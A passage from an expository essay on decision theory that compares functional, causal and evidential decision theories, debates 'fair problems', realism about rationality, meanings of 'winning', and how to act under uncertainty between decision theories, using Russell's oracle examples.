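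A commenter gives a simpler example, a game that pays $0 to anyone who has ever used LDT and $100 to everyone else. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree, for the same reason, that we can't require a theory to win in every problem. They think it is more reasonable to require that an agent not volunteer to lose money when she could walk away. A game that merely favours some theories doesn't make anyone do that, but the seller in their example gets CDT buyers to do it. Whether an agent meets this requirement still depends on which of her credences we use. An updateless agent who hands $100 to the counterfactual mugger is volunteering to lose money according to her present credences, but not according to her earlier ones.

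### Fair problems

Defenders of FDT usually reply that games which punish people for their decision theory are unfair and shouldn't count. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every problem where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. They include counterfactual behaviour to cover cases like the transparent boxes, where if an agent finds the large box empty, that is because of what she *would* have done if it had been full.

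Schwarz objects that an outcome can "depend" on an agent's behaviour in several senses. If her behaviour only has to be evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it has to affect the outcome, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. There may be a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but Schwarz thinks it would be tailored to FDT. MacAskill similarly objects that an argument about fair problems is weak if nobody can define them or explain why they are of special interest.

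To avoid the word "depends", one can call a problem fair if any two agents who would make the same choices after every possible observation have the same prospects. This excludes the game that pays $0 to users of LDT, since two people could press the same buttons and get different amounts. It also excludes the game against an LDT opponent who gives in to natural rocks but not to people who imitate them. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor is equally accurate about everybody, but not if he relies on nationality or on a brain scan that some two-boxers would pass.

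The twin prisoner's dilemma is fair in this sense only if the clone copies whoever is playing. If the clone is a particular person who will stay silent whatever Twinky does, an agent who confesses does better. Schwarz uses a similar point against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and a much better life. A defender of FDT could reply that a fair comparison would also give the CDT agent a father who followed CDT, but that again means replacing both programs instead of one.

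With this definition, something close to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is true almost automatically. If an agent's policy fixes her prospects and there are finitely many policies, then at least one policy has the highest expected utility at the start. An updateless agent who correctly identifies such a policy and follows it can't do worse on average than anyone else. Demski makes a similar claim about single-player games, but acknowledges that it doesn't cover multiplayer games or logical uncertainty. But the average is taken from the start, and someone who has already read the note about the bomb can fairly ask why she should still care about that average.

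*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post from 2026, uses a symmetry argument to defend comparing decision theories only on fair problems. For every game that pays $1,000,000 only to followers of CDT, there is another that pays it only to followers of FDT. If we give the two games equal weight, they cancel out. The post treats some deceptive games likewise. One predictor might simulate an agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem and fill the opaque box only if the simulated agent took both boxes, so that a CDT agent gets $1,001,000 and an FDT agent $1,000. Another predictor could fill it only if the simulated agent took one box, which reverses the two amounts. Once these games have cancelled out, only fair problems are left for comparing the theories.

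Newcomb's problem doesn't cancel in this way, because if a predictor openly rewards two-boxing instead of one-boxing, FDT agents also take both boxes and do as well as CDT agents. This is probably the best reason to treat problems that reward choices differently from problems that reward theories. One commenter still thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair, because its predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful option in their situation.

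The equal weights are also an assumption, since more people might dislike FDT than dislike CDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) points out that academic philosophers tend to think anyone who adopts FDT is silly, which is a real if minor disadvantage. An agent who wants to know which theory will serve her best has to take such disadvantages into account, however unfair they are.

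### Criteria and procedures

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing criteria of rightness with decision procedures. A criterion of rightness determines which acts are rational, whether or not anyone uses it to decide. A decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to decide. In MacAskill's example, the criterion of success in chess is checkmate, but a beginner who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She would do better with rules such as not bringing the queen out too early.

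CDT and EDT are usually meant as criteria for which acts are rational. MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT by saying that agents who follow it get more utility, which is a claim about decision procedures. If so, FDT is not a rival to CDT and EDT. One can hold that refusing to pay the blackmailer is irrational but that it is good to be the sort of person who refuses.

MacAskill calls a view of this kind global CDT. It applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we might want to evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting may be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people notice and respond. An act doesn't become rational by coming from a good character. This solution is tidy, but it has the uncomfortable result that someone with the best possible character will sometimes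 act irrationally, and will be right not to have become someone who never does.

FDT is unlikely to be the best procedure either. Which procedure serves someone best depends on her surroundings and her brain. MacAskill notes that a parent in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake should hope that her daughter follows anything else. The daughter would also cope better with rough rules than with the calculations of any of the three theories.

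Demski accepts the distinction between acts and procedures but thinks FDT still has an advantage. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and can choose which procedure to use in later problems will often want to switch to FDT, while an FDT agent will want to keep FDT. So CDT and EDT are unstable by their own standards in a way that FDT is not.

This is only partly right about CDT. If a CDT agent can rewrite herself before facing Newcomb's problem, she should become a one-boxer only if the predictor hasn't examined her yet, for the same reason she would sign a binding contract. If he has already examined her, she should make herself a two-boxer, even if he foresaw exactly how she would rewrite herself. The LessWrong discussion *Can you control the past* explains that the theory she installs still ignores correlations from before the change. People call this theory "Son-of-CDT", and it is different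 from FDT.

Critics also deny that choosing to install a decision procedure shows that the acts it later produces are rational. Installing a procedure is itself an act, and CDT can recommend it for its effects without endorsing everything the procedure will do. Yudkowsky and Soares find this position strange, since it could lead parents to hide books about the correct theory of rationality from their children. But parents might have reason to do that whatever the correct theory was. If an eccentric gave $1,000,000 to everyone who always took the alphabetically first option, a CDT agent might well install that rule, and so might an FDT agent, but that wouldn't show that alphabetical order has anything to do with rationality. A defender of FDT can exclude the eccentric's offer as unfair, but then FDT's stability counts in its favour only if we already have a reason to care about fair problems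 in particular.

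## Whether there is a fact about which function is correct

Garfinkel (2019) points out in *Realism and Rationality* that followers of CDT, EDT and FDT can argue about Newcomb's problem even though they agree about what one-boxers and two-boxers usually get, and about what would change if an agent had acted differently or had been born with a different theory. If there are no other facts about the case, it is hard to see what they disagree about.

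The claim that one function is correct is most naturally read as a claim about what the agent *should* do. *Realism* is the view that there are facts about what people should do or believe, and *anti-realism* is the view that there are none. Garfinkel argues that a decision theory can be correct only if realism is true. On this view, it makes little sense for an anti-realist to debate which decision theory is correct, since anti-realism implies that none is.

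Some anti-realists are *error theorists*, who hold that all claims about what people should do are false. On this view, "she should take one box" and "she should take both" are both false. Others are *non-cognitivists*, who think such sentences express attitudes instead of stating facts. "You should maximise expected utility" then means something like "Hurrah for maximising expected utility!"

### Defining "should" as winning

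Defining "should" in terms of winning would allow facts about which function is correct without positing anything mysterious. Garfinkel rejects this definition using the *triviality objection*, an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, a dying man cares only about having pleasure and avoiding pain. He can accept a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop.

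Suppose a year of torture is worth −1 to him and a year of the pleasure is worth 1. The chance of a trillion such years then adds 1 to his expected utility, which cancels out the torture, and the tiny chance of a lollipop makes the total positive. An expected utility theorist therefore tells him to accept. A theorist who favours risk aversion tells him to refuse, because he is almost certain to suffer for nothing. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the offer is worth barely more than −1, the value of torture with no prize.

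These two theorists seem to disagree about something real, but if "he should accept" just means "accepting maximises expected utility", the first has stated a tautology and the second has made a mistake in arithmetic. Defining "should" as "what someone acting in a winning way would do" is no better, since the man might win by accepting but almost certainly won't. Changing this to "what maximises *expected* winning" brings back the tautology. Defining it as "what conforms to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms" makes the advice to obey those axioms a tautology too.

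G. E. Moore made a similar point with his *open question argument*. Someone choosing between law and philosophy could know how happy each career would make her, how much she would earn and how disappointed her father would be, and still ask, "Given all this, what should I do?"

The triviality objection is convincing against anyone who treats the slogan about winning as a definition, but less convincing as an argument for realism. A non-cognitivist can agree that the two theorists aren't arguing about arithmetic and say that they have opposed attitudes to the gamble, just as two friends can disagree about whether to spend the day at the beach without either having missed a fact.

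Another response is that "should" is often shorthand. One commenter on Garfinkel's post compares it to a physicist saying that two things happened at the same time. There is no absolute simultaneity, but we know she means roughly the same time for someone on Earth. Another commenter points out that "if you want to get to the bakery, you should turn left" only describes the streets. Perhaps f likewise describes how to get what one wants.

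Garfinkel replies that some of these conditional claims aren't purely descriptive. Suppose someone argues that updating by the laws of probability leads to the truth in the limit of infinite evidence, so anyone who wants to understand the world should do it. A critic might answer that life is short and recommend a more cautious rule that protects against very bad errors. They could disagree even if both accepted the theorem about the limit. The dying man's case is similar, because his goal and all the probabilities are known. Turning left reliably gets people to the bakery, but accepting the offer has only a one in a trillion chance of getting him the pleasure, so he can't decide whether to accept by following the principle "If you want pleasure, do whatever leads to it."

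Garfinkel is sympathetic to realism but finds Sharon Street's evolutionary argument against it very hard to answer. Street argues that natural selection shaped our intuitions about what we should do but didn't select them for matching any independent facts, so if such facts exist, we have no good explanation of how we could have come to know them.

Parfit noted that if anti-realism is true, it can't also be true that we *should* believe it. Garfinkel thinks anti-realism undermines itself in this way. This is awkward for anti-realists, but as Parfit recognised, it doesn't refute their view, because a view can be true even if nobody has an obligation to believe it.

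### Decision theories and models of computation

The post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is any fact about which decision theory is right. It compares decision theories to formal models of computation, such as Turing machines, register machines and finite automata. People use whichever model suits the problem, without asking which one is true. On this view, the debate between CDT and EDT is more like an argument about the best programming language than one about the structure of benzene.

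The post lists eight things that "better decision theory" could mean. One is that the theory recommends the choice that would have the best results if a small miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice. In Newcomb's problem, that choice is taking both boxes, because the miracle happens too late to affect the prediction. Other meanings compare one-boxers with two-boxers or compare the programs that agents run, and the last two concern which programmers produce the most successful agents. The post argues that once we have chosen one of these meanings, there is nothing left to debate. For example, if choices are small miracles, CDT is best by definition.

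One might reply that the person in front of the boxes wants to know which boxes to take, and isn't asking about miracles or programmers. The post answers that our ordinary idea of a better choice doesn't work in such cases. Suppose someone has fallen off the Empire State Building and consults "Floating Decision Theory", on which she should float to the ground. Floating would be better than falling, but this doesn't count in favour of the theory, because she can't float. The post claims that Newcomb's problem has the same defect, since a predictor can be perfectly reliable only if the agent can't do anything other than what was predicted.

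This comparison isn't very convincing, because the woman choosing between boxes can pick up a second one if she decides to, while gravity prevents the other woman from floating whatever she decides. Similarly, a friend's knowing that you always order coffee doesn't prevent you from ordering tea. One commenter adds that floating would be the right choice for anyone who could do it, so it isn't a flaw in a theory that it recommends floating when that option is available.

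One commenter replies that we can rank models of computation by their power. A Turing machine can solve every problem that a finite automaton can, as well as others, such as checking whether the brackets in a formula of any length match. Turing machines and register machines can solve exactly the same problems. The commenter expects decision theories to form a similar partial ranking, in which some are better than others for agents able to use them.

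Another commenter compares decision theory to the study of materials before anyone knew about elements and molecules. Metalworkers, cooks and alchemists thought about materials in different ways, and it might have seemed that no one way was best overall. Modern chemistry then turned out to be far more accurate and useful than all of them. On this view, confusion about decision theory is a sign that we haven't yet found the right concepts.

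A third commenter asks what "better" means in these replies. Computer scientists agree to rank machines by which problems they can solve, and chemists could check whether a new theory helped them make better steel. Decision theorists have no such agreed metric. Ranking theories by generality would put Buchak's rule above expected utility, which is its special case where r(p) = p, but this wouldn't make Buchak's rule more correct, and we would still have to decide which r is rational.

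So the replies work only if we first agree on what decision theories are for. But the anti-realist conclusion doesn't follow, because a question with eight possible meanings can still have a correct answer under the one that matters to the person asking. The post claims only to have made a strong initial case.

### Rationality without facts about values

Many people who doubt that there are facts about what to value still think there are facts about how to pursue what one values. This position suits f particularly well because f takes U as given.

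*Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, by Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, includes the possibility that there are no facts about rationality. The first alternative is that there are facts about what every intelligent being should want. On the fifth, nothing determines what anyone should value, and a person's reflection on her values might end differently if she had drunk a cup of coffee first, but there are still facts about rationality. On the sixth, there are no normative facts at all, including facts about rationality. Dai suggests this could be because no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and there is no obvious or widely accepted way to determine which one "wins" overall.

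King's ultimatum game is an argument for the first half of that description, and the disputes about fair problems are some evidence for the second. But both halves could be true and the sixth alternative false. No medicine is best for every patient, yet there can be a fact about which one a given patient needs. Something can also be a fact even if people don't agree on how to find it out.

The fifth alternative is harder to defend than it may seem. Garfinkel argues that nearly all the usual objections to moral facts apply equally to facts about rationality. A fact that people should take one box in Newcomb's problem would be as mysterious as a fact that they should keep their promises. A defender could answer that facts about rationality follow from what it means to have a goal. That may be true of simple cases, such as not throwing away money one wants. But causal and evidential decision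 theorists both understand what it means to want money, and they still disagree about whether to take one box.

In 2018, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula for it, because an organism's fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought that many people in the LessWrong community treated rationality like momentum, for example by assuming that there is an ideal decision theory, and he was sceptical of this. He has since written that he now holds a view very close to the one he criticised.

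Even if rationality is like momentum, this doesn't settle whether realism is true. Garfinkel notes that a simple and powerful theory could describe intelligence even if there were no facts about what anyone should do. Similarly, defining momentum as mass times velocity doesn't imply that anything should have momentum.

### Four meanings of "winning"

Clifton and DiGiovanni object that "winning" gives little guidance, and their objection applies whether or not realism is true. They support it by considering four things the word might mean.

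Winning might mean avoiding *dominated strategies*, plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Money pumps and similar arguments show at most that an agent who avoids such plans acts *as if* she were maximising expected utility for some set of credences and utilities. They don't show which credences she should have, since someone who is sure that the moon landings were faked, and bets accordingly, can also avoid dominated strategies. An agent's credences don't have to be precise either, provided she sticks to a suitable plan.

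Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some methods of trying out strategies and keeping the most successful ones provably approach the best possible results. But the proofs hold only if one can see how each attempt turned out and try again. Someone who wants to improve the distant future will never see most of the effects of her actions, and some mistakes are permanent.

The third possibility is to rely on what has worked before, which requires believing that whatever made it work is still present. If a person defends that belief by its own past success, she has the same problem again. Clifton and DiGiovanni quote Yudkowsky's example of the hypothesis that Occam's razor works until 8 October 2007 and then stops. All the evidence up to that date fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that the razor will keep working. The second hypothesis is simpler, but that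 is a reason to believe it only if one already accepts Occam's razor.

Lastly, a theory might count as winning if it recommends what already seems right. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we judge actions by their consequences, a surprising recommendation isn't enough to show that a theory is wrong.

That is why Clifton and DiGiovanni turn to principles such as Occam's razor. They also mention the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. Once someone has used such principles to choose her initial credences and updated them on her evidence, "winning" can have a definite meaning, namely maximising expected utility by those credences. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't think this requires realism. They allow that in some sense anything probably goes, but say people can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling,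 as they do in ethics.

The strongest reply is that avoiding dominated plans rules out more than Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest. A commenter called Lukas defends this reply with an example. Suppose a friend asks a woman for advice about a charity. He will give it $2,000 if she recommends it, $1,000 if she says nothing and $0 if she advises against it. She can first read a report that is equally likely to contain good or bad news about the charity. Each $1,000 is worth m + 1 after good news and m − 1 after bad news, and she can say only that m lies between −10 and 10.

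| Plan | Gift after good news | Gift after bad news | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 | m |
| Follow the report | $2,000 | $0 | m + 1 |
| Always recommend | $2,000 | $2,000 | 2m |
| Always advise against | $0 | $0 | 0 |

She has no idea whether the charity does good, before or after reading the report. Yet for every value of m, following the report is better than saying nothing, because it moves $1,000 from the cases with bad news to the cases with good news. Her uncertainty therefore doesn't make every plan equally acceptable.

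Clifton and DiGiovanni reply in the thread that, by this argument, she should prefer one use of the report to another, but that it doesn't settle whether she should read reports at all when she could be doing something else. The table supports a similar answer. Always recommending the charity is better than following the report if m is above 1, and always advising against the charity is better if m is below −1, so she may still do either.

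Another, more ambitious argument in the thread is that anyone might have to bet on almost any question, so an agent who wants to avoid dominated plans should settle her odds in advance. She will then act as if she had one precise set of credences, and those credences must lie within her range, because she may bet only at odds within it. If this is right, she can't act as if m were 8 on Monday and −8 on Tuesday. But one person could act as if m were 8 for her whole life and always recommend the charity, while another acted as if it were −8 and never recommended it, and neither would follow a dominated plan. So Clifton and DiGiovanni seem to understate how consistent dominance requires an agent's choices to be, but they are right that it doesn't determine which choices to make.

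### Starting from the answer

Many decision theorists do use the fourth meaning of "winning". For instance, they start with the conviction that one should cooperate with one's twin, and prefer theories that agree. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) compares this to a man who can't work out the odds of a new dice game, feels strongly that he should play, and concludes that he will probably win. Believing that one should do something means believing that there are good reasons for it, so according to DiGiovanni the belief can only help us find those reasons and can't be one of them.

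Some supporters of FDT argue that an agent should think of herself as an algorithm, and defend this mainly by showing that it gives attractive answers in particular cases. DiGiovanni thinks we should first decide what an agent is and then see what follows about the twin, and this is a serious criticism of their defence.

One objection is that strong convictions may reflect good reasons that we can't yet put into words. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust intuition only where we have had a lot of feedback, and people rarely find out whether a hard-to-explain intuition about decision theory was tracking a good reason. It's also unclear how much the method can settle. DiGiovanni's example of a reason that needs no further support is that we should prefer A to B if A would certainly *cause* better consequences. Causal decision theorists will agree, but evidential decision theorists may say that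 this assumes what they deny.

The alternative is *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggests that this would lead to anti-realism about decision theory, because people who start with different intuitions would end up with different theories. That follows only if each person's equilibrium makes a theory correct for her. If it is her best way of looking for the truth, two people can reach different theories because at least one of them is wrong.

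### Uncertainty about decision theories

A realist who can't tell which theory is correct could divide her credence between them, as with any other uncertainty. Garfinkel points out that a committed anti-realist can't do this, because on her view there is no fact to be uncertain about.

An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct could simply average the values that the theories give each option, weighted by her credence in each theory. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is better by 979,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is better by 1,000 under CDT. If these numbers are on the same scale, she should take one box as soon as her credence in EDT is above about one in a thousand. Even someone 99% sure that CDT is right would therefore have to take one box, so a causal decision theorist may well suspect that the method is flawed.

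In *The Value of Normative Information* (2021), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell shows that simple averaging also fails a more basic test. Suppose Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or exchange it for a gamble on a fair coin, which gives her a coffee mug worth 96 if she wins and nothing if she loses. She is equally confident in expected utility theory and in Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². Under expected utility theory the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it, but under Buchak's rule it is worth 24, so she should keep the sticker.

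An oracle now offers to tell her, free of charge, which theory is correct. She would then follow that theory. It seems obvious that she should ask, but neither theory agrees:

| | Expected utility | Buchak's rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

As Rita sees it now, asking gives her a one in four chance of the mug, a one in four chance of nothing and an even chance of keeping the sticker. On both theories this is worth less than taking the gamble, and on the average it ranks last. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because Rita isn't certain that she will maximise expected utility afterwards, since she thinks the oracle might tell her not to.

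Russell's remedy is to count each theory's assessment only on the supposition that the theory is correct. If expected utility theory is correct, asking leads her to take the gamble, worth 48 on that theory. If Buchak's rule is correct, asking leads her to keep the sticker, worth 32. The average is now 40, more than for either of the other options, so she should ask. But Russell emphasises that the remedy isn't neutral between the two theories. Both imply that she shouldn't ask, so if she should, both are wrong.

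The remedy also has a drawback. If Rita always values free answers about decision theory and thinks risk aversion might be rational, she should sometimes refuse free information about ordinary facts. Russell illustrates this with Rico, who also divides his credence between the two theories. Rico can keep 23 units or take a bet that pays 23 if expected utility theory is correct. If Buchak's rule is correct, the payment depends on two coin tosses. He gets 32 if the first lands tails. If it lands heads, the second toss determines whether he gets 96 or 0.

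By expected utility theory, an agent does equally well by keeping 23 units or taking the bet, so Buchak's rule breaks the tie. At the start, under that rule the bet is worth 22, so he should keep the 23 units. If he sees the first toss, the bet is worth 24 to him after heads and 32 after tails. He would take the bet either way, so he should refuse to look. Russell finds this conflict puzzling and doesn't claim to know whether we should give up the value of one kind of information or of both.

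Any rule Rita uses to weigh the theories is a further function of her credences in the theories and their assessments of her options. She may doubt this function too, since she could average the assessments or, more cautiously, give more weight to whichever theory rates an option lower. If she needs a third function to choose between these two, she may need a fourth to choose between versions of the third, and so on.

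Higher levels of weighing might matter less and less. Suppose two decision theories give an option values of 10 and 0, two ways of weighing those theories give it 6 and 3, and two ways of weighing those methods give it 5 and 4. If the gap between the values keeps shrinking towards zero, the agent can act on the value they converge on. But this works only if the theories and all the ways of weighing use a common scale, and the gap might stop shrinking.

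Russell argues that no endless series of levels is needed, because doubt about how to weigh decision theories is itself doubt about what one should do. The correct theory of what to do already covers that doubt, even if no one knows which theory is correct. This ends the regress for a realist, much as Lipman's fixed point ended the regress of deciding how to decide. But Rita may still be unable to find out whether she should ask the oracle.
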